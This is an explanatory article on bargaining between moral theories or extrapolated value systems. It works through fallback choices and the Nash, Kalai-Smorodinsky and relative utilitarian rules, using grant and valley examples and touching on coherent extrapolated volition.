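# Bargaining between extrapolated value systems: the choice of fallback and solution rule

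## Value systems as parties to a bargain

Bargaining between value systems is a proposed way to decide what to do when careful thought about what matters leads to more than one answer. The method comes from bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties with conflicting aims might settle on one of several agreements that would benefit them all. Here the parties are value systems, each of which may be a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, or what a person would want after long and well-informed reflection. The method is meant to give each value system some influence on the decision, even when nobody can establish which one is correct or measure their concerns on a common scale.

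### Extrapolation and its endpoints

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference entry on a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses "extrapolating" someone's wishes to mean working out what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments, understood themselves better and, to some degree, had more self-control. For example, if a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring lemonade because the friend would have asked for it had they known. Similarly, someone who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. An endpoint is a value system at which this process settles.

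Extrapolating one person's values is not guaranteed to lead to a single endpoint. Greater self-control raises the question of which part of a person should control the others, and Arbital leaves that open. Or suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. They might revise these preferences on learning that they are circular, but the revision might depend a good deal on how a teacher explains the problem. Two explanations could then lead to two endpoints, and it is hard to see what further fact about the person would select one of them. There is even more room for divergence between people. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that all human beings start from the same implicit moral questions, so two people may reasonably expect to disagree even after full extrapolation.

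A person who foresees several possible endpoints of reflection is in much the same position as one who cannot decide between moral theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than morally relevant facts. Somebody might know what a chicken goes through on a farm and still not know whether that matters morally. Philosophers describe this uncertainty with credences. For example, a person might give 60 per cent probability to a theory on which only humans count and 40 per cent to one on which all sentient animals do. A similar number could express how likely reflection is to end at a given endpoint. The analogy is limited because a credence is the probability that a theory is true, while two endpoints of the same person might both be legitimate without either being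 the true one.

Proposals for bargaining between moral theories assume that a person's moral credences affect what that person ought to do. Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny this.

### Two simpler rules and their faults

The most direct response to moral uncertainty is to follow the most probable theory and disregard the rest, a rule philosophers call "my favourite theory". This rule ignores how much is at stake under each theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an agent with 49 per cent credence that the members of some species have moral standing, who can do a human being a very slight favour by massively harming those animals. If the theory with the other 51 per cent recommends the favour, so does the rule. The rule also depends on how one counts theories. An agent who distinguishes many slightly different versions of one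 moral outlook may have less than one per cent credence in each, and the most probable version then governs every decision. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* argues that the rule sometimes prescribes a series of choices that together have worse expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory in which the agent has any credence. He finds the same fault in several other rules that avoid comparing value across theories. Bargaining also avoids such comparisons, so its defenders have to answer his argument.

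The main rival is to maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which means choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted average of moral value across theories. MEC applies the standard treatment of factual uncertainty to moral uncertainty. Suppose a doctor can prescribe drug A, a partial cure worth 90, or one of two other drugs. One is a complete cure, worth 100, and the other kills the patient, at −100, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Drug A has an expected value of 90, while each of the others has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. The doctor should prescribe A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug. An agent who reasons about moral theories in the same way will consider how much is at stake under each theory, so a 49 per cent chance that an option is an atrocity will count heavily against it.

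The doctor's arithmetic works because all the numbers measure how the patient fares. Moral theories do not come with a common measure. Take an agent who can kill one person to save five, and who divides credence evenly between utilitarianism and a theory that prohibits killing. Under utilitarianism, killing is better by a net four lives. Call the wrong of killing under the other theory w. MEC recommends killing if 0.5 × 4 exceeds 0.5 × w, that is, if w is less than 4, but neither theory gives a value for w in units of lives. Defenders of MEC have tried to find values that two theories share, to postulate a universal scale of choiceworthiness, or to stretch each theory's scale until the ranges or the variances match. All three approaches remain controversial. The first works only for theories that overlap, and the results of the third depend on which options are used to measure the spread.

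*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) compares an agent torn between moral theories to a group that disagrees but can act only as a whole. Other philosophers have applied voting rules to moral theories, but those rules use only the order in which each theory ranks the options. Bargaining theory also uses how much better one option is than another on each theory's own scale, without requiring a common scale.

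### The parts of a bargaining problem

An example that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use for another purpose has nearly all the elements of a bargaining problem. Abdullah runs a grant programme and has four applications. He is undecided between a utilitarianism on which all sentient creatures have moral status and one on which only humans do. The numbers give each grant's choiceworthiness under each theory.

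| Grant | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research by injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The two theories are the parties. Each has a weight, which here is Abdullah's credence in it. Theories have no welfare of their own, so saying that a theory gains or loses from an agreement is shorthand for how the agreement ranks by that theory's standards.

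The numbers are utilities, which represent preferences over lotteries. The all-species theory gives disease eradication 15, halfway between cash transfers at 10 and leaflets at 20, so it ranks eradication level with a coin toss between the other two. The humans-only theory gives eradication 9, transfers 10 and leaflets 0, so it ranks eradication level with a 90 per cent chance of transfers and a 10 per cent chance of leaflets. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that numbers of this kind can represent all of a party's preferences over lotteries if those preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions. Some moral theories do not satisfy them. A Kantian who sorts acts into the permitted and the forbidden has no view on whether murder is ten times as wrong as lying, and some theories rank gambles only by their worst outcomes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that they do not know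 how to bring such theories into the bargain, and MEC has the same problem.

Lotteries fix a party's utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Multiplying every entry in the all-species column by 100 and adding 7 gives eradication 1,507, transfers 1,007 and leaflets 2,007. Eradication is still level with the coin toss, so the theory is unchanged. Comparisons across the columns are therefore meaningless. The table does not show that moving from transfers to eradication benefits the all-species theory more than it harms the humans-only theory, although 5 is a larger number than 1. Intervals within a column can be compared. Moving from transfers to eradication lowers the humans-only theory's utility by a tenth as much as moving from transfers to leaflets would. With only two options, even this comparison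 is impossible, because a column with two entries records only which option is better.

The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that Abdullah can bring about. The four grants give four points on a graph with each theory's utility on its own axis. If he can also draw lots, he gets the points in between. An even chance of transfers or leaflets has an expected utility of 15 for the all-species theory and 5 for the humans-only theory, which is the midpoint of the line between the two grants. Other odds give the other points on the line, and lotteries over three or four grants fill in the interior. The set is then convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it has no gaps at which a solution rule would have to jump or break a tie. But a lottery is a compromise only in expectation, because after the draw one theory has its favourite grant and the other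 may have nothing. The model still treats the lottery exactly like a sure outcome with the same expected utilities.

Some feasible points are wasteful. The even lottery between transfers and leaflets gives (15, 5), while disease eradication gives (15, 9), which is better for one theory and no worse for the other. Such a change is a Pareto improvement. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible points from which no Pareto improvement is possible. In Abdullah's case, the rat experiments are far from the frontier, which consists of transfers, eradication, leaflets, and the lotteries between transfers and eradication and between eradication and leaflets.

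The model must also specify what happens if the parties fail to agree, and which frontier point they settle on if they do. The fallback is the outcome without an agreement, and the disagreement point is the set of utilities it gives the parties. Several solution rules can select the agreement. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and the relative utilitarian solution maximizes the sum of utilities after rescaling each party's utility to run from 0 to 1. None of these rules requires a prior comparison of the parties' utility units.

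### Why somebody has to choose the fallback

The fallback rules out any agreement that is worse than the fallback for some party. Suppose the money goes to cash transfers if there is no agreement. The humans-only theory then has 10, and no other feasible point gives it as much. Cash transfers therefore win whatever Abdullah's credences are, as long as he gives the humans-only theory some credence. If the fallback is the leaflets, the leaflets win for the corresponding reason.

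The fallback also affects how much each party has at stake in reaching an agreement. Suppose that Abdullah gives the two theories equal credence and uses the Nash solution, and that making no grant counts as 0 under both. With no grant as the fallback, disease eradication has a product of gains of 15 × 9 = 135, against 10 × 10 = 100 for transfers, and it also beats every lottery. If the rat experiments are the fallback instead, the all-species theory starts from −50, so it gains 60 from transfers and 65 from eradication. The products are then 60 × 10 = 600 for transfers and 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication, so the money goes to transfers, the option that the humans-only theory ranks highest. The rat experiments are not carried out in either case, but naming them as the fallback weakens the bargaining position of the all-species theory, which ranks them far below no grant.

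There is usually a fact about what happens if negotiations between people break down. The union strikes, or the owner keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. The negotiators may be wrong about this outcome or try to change it with threats, but it does not depend on the theorist who models the negotiation. Two moral theories in Abdullah's mind cannot break off negotiations in this way. If he stops deliberating, he will still do something, but his action will reflect his habits or mood more than either theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the talk of bargaining is only metaphorical and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen without agreement. They conclude that the task is to select a disagreement point that makes the whole procedure give satisfactory advice.

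If designers may pick the fallback by looking at the verdicts, the procedure will tend to return the intuitions they brought to it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, object that the disagreement point becomes a "theoretical free variable". They want a fallback with an independent rationale and find one in the marketplace, where traders own things before they start to trade. Each theory owns a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and spends that share as it likes if the theories reach no deal. The analogy constrains the choice of fallback, but somebody must still decide that a market is the right thing to imitate, since no one has given moral theories property. It also requires divisible resources, so for a choice such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley, Kaczmarek and colleagues have to stipulate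 a different fallback.

### One mind or many people

So far the parties have been theories inside one agent. The same mathematics applies to the extrapolated wishes of many people, but the two settings differ in ways that matter for the fallback and the weights. A distinction in Robinson's *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2023) helps explain why. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, there is a fact to find, and their opinions are evidence about it. Robinson calls a method that uses opinions this way an epistemic solution. If Carla wants a skiing holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, no fact about which is better could settle the matter, so they need a compromise solution, which aims at an outcome that is fair or acceptable to both. According to Robinson, moral disagreement is hard because it is not obvious which kind of solution it calls for.

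Abdullah's case has features of both. His weights are probabilities, and more evidence or argument could shift them. If he later becomes certain of one theory, he has no reason to keep the bargain, and abandoning it wrongs no one. When the parties are people whose extrapolated wishes still conflict, those who lose out can complain. Their weights express how much say each ought to have, which is a question of fairness that further evidence about morality may not settle. The fallback is also less plainly an invention, because a real state of the world would continue if they reached no agreement. The procedure's designer must still decide whether to use that state or something else as the fallback.

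The best-known proposal of the second kind is coherent extrapolated volition, under which a very advanced AI would do what most people's extrapolated wishes agree on. Where wishes diverge, as they may over pizza toppings, the Arbital entry recommends that the AI leave the matter alone. If two people want different juices and there is only one kind to bring, it recommends a juice that both like. Failing that, it recommends one that the first likes and the second does not much mind, with a coin toss to decide who wins. Leaving the matter alone and tossing a coin would be quite different fallbacks if the parties bargained.

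People also have wishes about each other. Bargaining theory allows a utility function to include any preference, whether it concerns the holder's own life or somebody else's. Most wishes about others are harmless or kind. But a party may sincerely want outcomes that are terrible for the others, who then benefit greatly if it merely refrains from pursuing them. How much it can obtain in return for refraining depends on what the fallback would have allowed it to do.

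## One dispute settled by the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian rules

Even when the fallback is fixed, the outcome of a bargain depends on the solution rule. In a constructed example, someone must decide a valley's future and, after reflection, finds two value systems equally credible. One, the wilderness party, wants the valley left alone. The other, the housing party, wants homes for people who lack them. Option A leaves the whole valley wild, option C covers it with homes, and option M puts a compact town at one end. If the parties don't agree, the valley becomes a quarry, which each considers exactly as bad as the other's favourite option.

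The quarry has a utility of 0 for both parties, and each party's favourite has a utility of 1. With the wilderness party's utility written first, the options are A = (1, 0), M = (0.8, 0.4) and C = (0, 1), and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The 0.8 means that the wilderness party is indifferent between the compact town and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of a wild valley and a 20 per cent chance of a quarry. The parties can also agree on lotteries.

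Let x be the wilderness party's utility and y the housing party's. The Pareto frontier consists of two line segments that meet at M. Between C and M, y = 1 − 0.75x, so the housing party loses 0.75 for each unit the wilderness party gains. Between M and A, y = 2(1 − x), so the housing party loses 2 for each unit.

### Three answers

The relative utilitarian solution divides each party's utility by the most that party can get and maximizes the sum. Both maxima are 1 here, so the sum is x + y, which is 1 for A, 1.2 for M and 1 for C. A lottery's sum is an average of the sums of its prizes, so no lottery exceeds 1.2, and the rule selects M, the compact town, at (0.8, 0.4).

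The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, (x − 0)(y − 0). Between C and M the product is x(1 − 0.75x), which is highest at x = 2/3, where y = 1/2. The product there is 0.333, against 0.32 at M, and it falls further between M and A. The agreement is therefore (0.667, 0.5), a lottery with a five-sixths chance of the compact town and a one-sixth chance of homes everywhere. The product rises as long as one party's percentage gain exceeds the other's percentage loss. If the parties start at M and the wilderness party gives up 0.01 of utility, it loses 1.25 per cent of what it has, while the housing party gains 0.0075, or almost 1.9 per cent. The two percentages are equal at (0.667, 0.5), so the product stops rising there.

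The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their ideal gains. Each party's ideal gain is 1, so x must equal y. Solving x = 1 − 0.75x gives x = 4/7, so the agreement is (0.571, 0.571). This is a five-sevenths chance of the compact town and a two-sevenths chance of homes everywhere.

### Nash's axioms and the one that Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced

Bargaining theorists usually defend a rule by showing that it alone satisfies a set of conditions, called axioms. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) reviews the main axioms for a model of cooperation between agents with different values who cannot communicate. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy three of them. Pareto optimality requires the agreement to lie on the frontier. Scale invariance requires the agreement to stay the same when a party's zero or unit changes. A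 rule for theories without a common unit almost has to satisfy this axiom, but it gives a party for which the valley matters little the same influence as one for which it matters greatly, provided their preferences over lotteries have the same shape. Anonymity requires that swapping the parties' positions swaps their payoffs. This expresses equal standing between people, but for moral theories it makes sense only when the agent gives them equal credence.

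Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, added independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that an agreement chosen from a large feasible set also be chosen from any smaller set that still contains it. (The economist Kenneth Arrow's axiom of the same name instead forbids society's ranking of the available options to depend on how people rank unavailable ones.) In the valley, the line from C through M reaches (1.333, 0) when extended. If everything in the triangle under this line were feasible, measuring the wilderness party's utility in units of 1.333 would make it run from 0 to 1 and make the triangle symmetrical. Anonymity and Pareto optimality would then select the line's midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which is (0.667, 0.5) in the original units. The real feasible set lies inside the triangle and contains this point, so by independence the point is also Nash's solution for the real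 set.

The independence step removes every outcome in which the wilderness party gets more than 1, including its best outcome in the triangle, without reducing its share. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms for two parties. Their solution agrees with Nash's in the triangle. In the real valley, however, the wilderness party's ideal gain is 1 instead of 1.333, and under their solution its share falls from 0.667 to 0.571.

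It is unclear whether an unused option should matter in a bargain between value systems. A moral theory's verdict on the compact town does not change when a grander nature reserve turns out to be impossible, which favours independence. But the list of options is also the only evidence of how large a concession the town is, because a utility of 0.8 has meaning only relative to the outcomes assigned 0 and 1.

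Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with monotonicity. If the feasible set grows so that the wilderness party can get at least as much as before at every level of housing utility, the wilderness party must not end up with less. Suppose planners discover option D, a larger town with a wildlife corridor, worth (0.6, 0.8). The compact town now lies on the line between D and A. This expansion meets the condition and leaves both parties' ideal gains unchanged. The Nash solution nevertheless moves to D, so the wilderness party drops from 0.667 to 0.6. The relative utilitarian solution also moves to D, where the utilities sum to 1.4, and the wilderness party drops from 0.8 to 0.6. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both parties rise from 0.571 to 0.667.

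If the parties were people, the Nash and relative utilitarian rules would give the wilderness party a motive to suppress the planners' report. But theories held by one person cannot suppress a report, and it is not obvious that a theory has a claim to benefit when new options suit it. Treutlein rejects the idea of fairness behind the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution even for agents with their own goals. On this view, equal division of the gains makes sense only if there is something like money that is worth the same to both sides.

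Models of actual haggling also support the Nash solution. In the best-known model, players take turns making offers, and bargaining may break down after each refusal. As the chance of a breakdown approaches zero, the agreement that rational players reach approaches the Nash solution. This is a reason to expect the Nash solution when people or AI systems actually negotiate, but the case for applying it to theories in one person's mind must rest entirely on the axioms.

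### The axioms for adding up

The sum x + y seems to compare the parties' welfare, which scale invariance was supposed to rule out. The defence is that the comparison comes from the options themselves. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) start from the argument that the strength of someone's preference between two options can show only in how that person compares both with other options. They weaken Arrow's axioms for ranking options on behalf of a society, chiefly by removing the part of his independence axiom that makes society's ranking insensitive to the intensity of preferences. The only rule that satisfies the weakened axioms scales each person's utility from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, then adds the scaled utilities.

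Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule from closely related axioms that are easier to interpret. Besides a Pareto condition and anonymity, they use separability and invariance. Under separability, the rate at which society trades one party's satisfaction against another's depends only on those two parties' preferences. For an undecided agent, gaining some credence in a third theory should therefore not change the rate of trade between wilderness and housing. Separability also rules out giving a party extra protection because its preferences are unusual, which some people would want in a society. Invariance applies when each party is indifferent between a given option and some lottery over the remaining options. If a party changes its mind about which lottery that is, the rates of trade should stay the same. Their proof needs at least three parties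 and more than six times as many options as parties, so it does not cover the valley.

Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, studies the division of a stock of resources and weights each person's utility by the inverse of the most utility that person could get from the whole stock. The axiom in his title says that society should regard all outcomes in which one person gets everything as equally bad. In the valley, A and C are the two dictatorships. Treating them as equally bad fixes the exchange rate at one unit on the wilderness scale to one unit on the housing scale. The axiom is plausible among people of equal standing, but an agent who thinks the wilderness party is much more likely to be right has no reason to accept it.

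Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* (2024) gives a derivation for two parties that can be illustrated with the valley example. Its central axiom is that lotteries bring no benefit: if an agreement is best when the parties cannot draw lots, it must still be among the best when they can. The Nash solution violates this axiom. Without lotteries it selects the compact town, which has a Nash product of 0.32, while the other two options have products of zero. With lotteries it selects a mixture of M and C over either option alone. A person whose preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions never ranks a lottery above all of its prizes. A group of people may not have to behave like such a person, but this objection is weaker when the parties are value systems and a single agent has to choose.

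Peitler's proof starts from an imaginary symmetrical dispute with two efficient agreements, (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). By symmetry, the rule must select both. By the axiom on lotteries, both remain selected when the parties can draw lots. Under a further axiom, any lottery between two best agreements is also best, so the rule must select every point on the line between them, where x + y = 1.2. The valley's feasible set lies on or below this line, touches it only at M, and gives each party the same maximum of 1 as in the imaginary dispute. Peitler uses a weaker form of Nash's independence axiom, which applies only when removing options leaves the parties' maxima unchanged. Since they are unchanged here, the rule must select M.

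The result can depend on where the scale starts. Peitler puts the zero at the disagreement point and excludes any option that is worse than that for either party, while Dhillon and Mertens put it at the worst option. The two zeros coincide for the valley options considered so far. They differ once we add option E, a reservoir that floods the valley and an existing town, worth (0, −2). No one would choose E over C, which is just as good for the wilderness party and far better for the housing party. On Peitler's scale nothing changes. On a scale from worst to best, the housing party's utilities run from −2 to 1, so its 0 becomes 0.667 and its 0.4 becomes 0.8. The sum is now 1.667 for A and 1.6 for M, so adding E gives the wilderness party the entire valley. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow had observed this sensitivity to dominated options in 1951.

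Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, describe two ways to choose the options that set each party's scale. The scale can cover only the options now available, which causes the problem with the reservoir, or every possible option in the setting, available or not. In the second case, putting the reservoir on the agenda has no effect, because the scale already allowed for it. *Quantifying Inefficiency* describes Dhillon and Mertens as assuming a set broad enough to contain each person's best and worst alternative. But somebody then has to decide how bad things could possibly get. If the housing party can conceive of a disaster at −99, the difference between a quarry and homes for everyone takes up one hundredth of its scale, and the party has almost no influence over the valley. This may be right for a value system that cares mainly about preventing disasters,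 since its influence returns whenever a disaster is at stake. But it also makes the verdict on a local dispute depend on guesses about extremes irrelevant to that dispute.

### Unequal weights and corner solutions

Suppose that further reading raises the agent's credence in the wilderness party to 0.8. The relative utilitarian solution now maximizes 0.8x + 0.2y, which is 0.8 for A, 0.72 for M and 0.2 for C. It therefore selects A, a corner solution in which the whole valley stays wild and the housing party gets nothing. The weighted Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, each raised to the power of its party's weight. This product is x^0.8 × y^0.2, and it is highest at M, (0.8, 0.4). Peitler credits Juan Dubra with an asymmetric version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. A simple way to weight that solution is to make each party's fraction of its ideal gain proportional to its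 weight. Here x must be four times y, which gives (0.889, 0.222).

| Rule | Equal weights | Wilderness party at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarian | (0.8, 0.4): M | (1, 0): A |
| Nash | (0.667, 0.5): M with chance 5/6, C with chance 1/6 | (0.8, 0.4): M |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (0.571, 0.571): M with chance 5/7, C with chance 2/7 | (0.889, 0.222): A with chance 4/9, M with chance 5/9 |

Apart from ties, the relative utilitarian solution is C when the credence in the wilderness party is below 3/7, M when it is between 3/7 and 2/3, and A when it is above 2/3. An agent with a credence of 0.66 therefore builds the compact town and one with 0.67 builds nothing, though nobody knows their moral credences that precisely. The weighted Nash solution stays at M for credences from 0.6 to 0.8 and then moves gradually towards A, reaching (0.9, 0.2) at a credence of 0.9.

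The jumps come from adding the parties' gains. All agreements with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and maximizing the sum means pushing this line outwards as far as it can go while still touching the feasible set. Because the set has straight edges, the line last touches it at a corner, or along a whole edge if there is a tie. In the valley, the corners are the pure options. Beyond M, the housing party loses two units for each unit the wilderness party gains, so A wins as soon as the wilderness party has more than twice the housing party's weight. The sum counts the housing party's last gains the same as any others, whereas the Nash product falls to zero when that party gains nothing.

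If the compact town did not exist, the frontier would be the straight line from A to C, and any credence above one half would give the wilderness party everything. On a smoothly curved frontier, adding weighted utilities can produce a compromise. For example, if the frontier were a quarter circle of radius 1, a weight of 0.8 would give about (0.97, 0.24). How often relative utilitarianism ends in a corner therefore depends on whether a party approaching zero has to give up more and more utility for each unit the other gains. With credences as weights, relative utilitarianism is MEC applied after each theory's scale has been stretched to the same range, so MEC has the same tendency to end in corners.

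Börgers and Choo give an example in which small changes in ratings change which option has the highest sum. One person rates three options 1, slightly over 0.5 and 0. The other rates them 0, slightly under 0.5 and 1, with a shortfall half the size of the first person's excess. The middle option therefore wins narrowly. If the differences from 0.5 shrink to zero, all three options tie. If their signs are reversed, the other two options tie for first place.

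### The least a party can get

The weighted Nash solution guarantees each party at least its weight times its ideal gain. To prove this, we measure utilities as gains over the disagreement point and assume that some agreement gives every party a gain. Let g₁, g₂, …, gₙ be the gains at the weighted Nash solution, with weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ that add up to 1. These gains maximize the weighted product, so they also maximize its logarithm, w₁ ln g₁ + … + wₙ ln gₙ.

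Take any other feasible agreement, with gains h₁, …, hₙ, none of them negative. Because the parties can use lotteries, they could move a tiny step from the Nash solution towards this agreement. The step cannot raise the sum of logarithms, which is already at its maximum, so

w₁(h₁ − g₁)/g₁ + … + wₙ(hₙ − gₙ)/gₙ ≤ 0.

Since the weights add up to 1, this is the same as w₁h₁/g₁ + … + wₙhₙ/gₙ ≤ 1. If the other agreement is the one that gives the first party its ideal gain, I₁, the first term is w₁I₁/g₁. No term in the sum is negative, so w₁I₁/g₁ ≤ 1, which means g₁ ≥ w₁I₁. The same argument works for every other party.

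In the valley with equal weights, each party is guaranteed at least 0.5, and the housing party gets exactly that. When the wilderness party's weight is 0.8, the minimum shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the housing party gets double its minimum. The weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky solution meets the same guarantee for two parties. If they drew lots for their favourites with chances equal to their weights, each would get at least its minimum share. The solution gives them shares that are at least as large as these minimums and in the same proportions. The relative utilitarian solution doesn't guarantee a minimum share, as the housing party's share of zero shows.

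This is a substantial guarantee for two or three moral theories, but for eight billion people with equal weights it is only one eight-billionth of each person's ideal gain. That is worth as much to a person as one ticket in a lottery with eight billion tickets, where the prize is the best outcome for them that leaves nobody below the fallback. The inequality also gives the parties a collective guarantee. If some agreement would give everyone 90 per cent of their ideal gain, the Nash solution cannot leave everyone below 90 per cent, though it can still leave a particular person close to the guaranteed minimum.

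### Three or more parties

Equal fractions may be impossible when there are more than two parties. Suppose a third value system that cares only about stopping the quarry joins the dispute over the valley. A, M, C and any lottery among them give it a utility of 1, but the other two parties cannot both have 1. All three fractions are equal only if the quarry is certain to be dug, which gives everyone 0. The rule in Imai (1983), *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, gives up strict equality and instead makes the lowest fraction as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. In the valley it gives (0.571, 0.571, 1). The Nash solution does not need to be changed, because the third party's gain multiplies every product by the same number, so the other two remain at (0.667, 0.5).

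Treutlein raises a different problem, which arises when parties want the same thing. Three players divide a surplus worth 1, and two of them have identical utility functions and so share a goal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution splits the surplus equally between the shared goal and the third player's goal, as if the pair were one player. Treutlein thinks this is wrong because there are two of them. The equal-weight Nash solution gives the shared goal two thirds.

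Weights make the problem worse for moral theories. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories that disagree about how to divide a sum of money, and each values money for its cause at a constant rate. The weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky solution splits the money in half. Then the agent notices that the first theory has two versions, which differ on a point unrelated to the money, and gives each a credence of 0.25. Each version's fraction of its maximum gain must now be half the rival theory's, so the two versions' common cause gets one third of the money and the rival's cause gets two thirds. Choosing the most probable theory similarly depends on how finely the agent divides the theories. The weighted Nash solution avoids this dependence because the two versions' exponents add up to the original 0.5. The relative utilitarian solution also avoids it.

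Treutlein also reports an axiom that supports the Nash solution when there are many parties. If some parties keep what they get under the agreement and the others renegotiate among themselves, the others should end up where they were. Together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance and anonymity, this axiom can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives. It suits value systems that may be too numerous to consider all at once, because a local dispute can be reopened without changing the rest of the settlement.

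### Equal ranges or equal variances

An agent can also give every party's utilities the same variance before adding them, instead of stretching them to equal ranges. It subtracts each party's average utility over the options and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the utilities spread around the average. Treutlein reports that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend this method as a way to give parties equal voting power. Under strong assumptions of ignorance about what the parties want, each is equally likely to change which option wins. In the valley with equal weights, the two parties' standard deviations over A, M and C are about 0.43 and 0.41, so the scales hardly differ and M wins again.

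Treutlein objects that variance scaling can leave a party worse off than it would be with no compromise. In his example, two players who each pursue their own goals reach (0, 0). The other possible outcomes are (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). Both players' utilities have the same variance, so the rule selects the outcome with the highest sum, (−1, 3), which leaves the first player worse off than at (0, 0). Range scaling over all four outcomes makes the same choice, because both players' utilities also have a range of 4. The problem is that both rules add utilities without regard to the fallback. Peitler's version avoids this by considering only agreements that leave each party at least as well off as the fallback.

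A second objection applies to scaling utilities by variance but not by range. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers an AI that maximizes the sum of everybody's variance-scaled utilities. One person, Bob, gives the highest possible utility to exactly one option and the lowest to all others. An ordinary person has many options close to the best and many close to the worst, because changing a few details of a good or bad world makes little difference to them. Bob's utilities hardly vary, so equalizing the variances greatly magnifies his one preference. Cederborg concludes that Bob would outvote billions of people, even if they all regarded his option as the worst, and that the same holds for two other proposed ways of equalizing the spread.

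The arithmetic confirms this if every option counts equally towards the variance. With N options, Bob's standard deviation is about 1/√N, so the distance between his favourite and everything else becomes about √N after rescaling. For somebody whose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is about 0.29, and the distance between best and worst becomes about 3.5. Eight billion such people can therefore lose at most about 28 billion in total if Bob gets his favourite. He wins once √N exceeds 28 billion, which takes around 10²¹ options. Cederborg's options include designs for a successor AI in which each person's delegate has anywhere between 0 and 10²⁰ votes. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to allocate votes to just two delegates.

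Cederborg thinks the problem does not arise between moral theories, partly because a person deciding what to do considers far fewer actions. Having fewer actions reduces the problem but does not remove it. With 100 actions, a theory that values only one of them has a distance of about 10 after rescaling, so it has nearly three times the weight of an ordinary theory with the same credence. This distorts the result but does not let that theory dominate. Cederborg adds that a person is unlikely to give credence to a theory that values harm to other theories, whereas some people do want others harmed.

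Scaling from 0 to 1 caps Bob's influence. However many options there are, his favourite is worth 1 to him and everything else 0, so his gain can offset at most one other person's move from their best option to their worst. If billions of people regard his option as the worst, he loses by billions to one. He still has an advantage when the others have little at stake. If his option lowers the utility of ninety-nine people by 0.01 each, their combined loss is 0.99, and Bob gets his way because he gains 1.

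## The same dispute with inaction, the status quo or random dictatorship as the fallback

So far the fallback for the valley has been a quarry. Suppose the quarry goes ahead if the decision-maker does nothing, because a mining company holds a permit that takes effect unless somebody else uses the land. Instead of inaction, the fallback could be the status quo, in which the local council keeps renewing its policy of selling single plots and scattered houses slowly fill the valley. This is worth 0.2 to the wilderness party and 0.5 to the housing party. A third possible fallback is random dictatorship, a lottery that carries out each party's favourite option with a probability equal to the party's weight. With equal weights, a wild valley and homes everywhere are equally likely, so each party's expected value is 0.5.

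The options remain A = (1, 0), M = (0.8, 0.4), C = (0, 1) and the lotteries among them.

### Moving the disagreement point

With random dictatorship as the fallback, neither party accepts less than 0.5. Between C and M the frontier is y = 1 − 0.75x, so the wilderness party gets 0.5 at (0.5, 0.625) and the housing party gets 0.5 at (0.667, 0.5). The possible agreements lie between these two points. The compact town, M, is no longer among them, because it gives the housing party only 0.4.

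The wilderness party's ideal gain is now 0.667 − 0.5 = 0.167, and the housing party's is 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125. If both parties get half their ideal gains, they reach the frontier, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (0.583, 0.5625). The Nash solution maximizes (x − 0.5)(0.5 − 0.75x), a quadratic that is zero at both ends of the segment, so it peaks halfway between them, again at (0.583, 0.5625).

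With the status quo as the fallback, the possible agreements run from (0.2, 0.85) to (0.667, 0.5). Both rules again select the midpoint, (0.433, 0.675).

| Fallback | Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction (the quarry) | (0, 0) | (0.667, 0.5) | (0.571, 0.571) |
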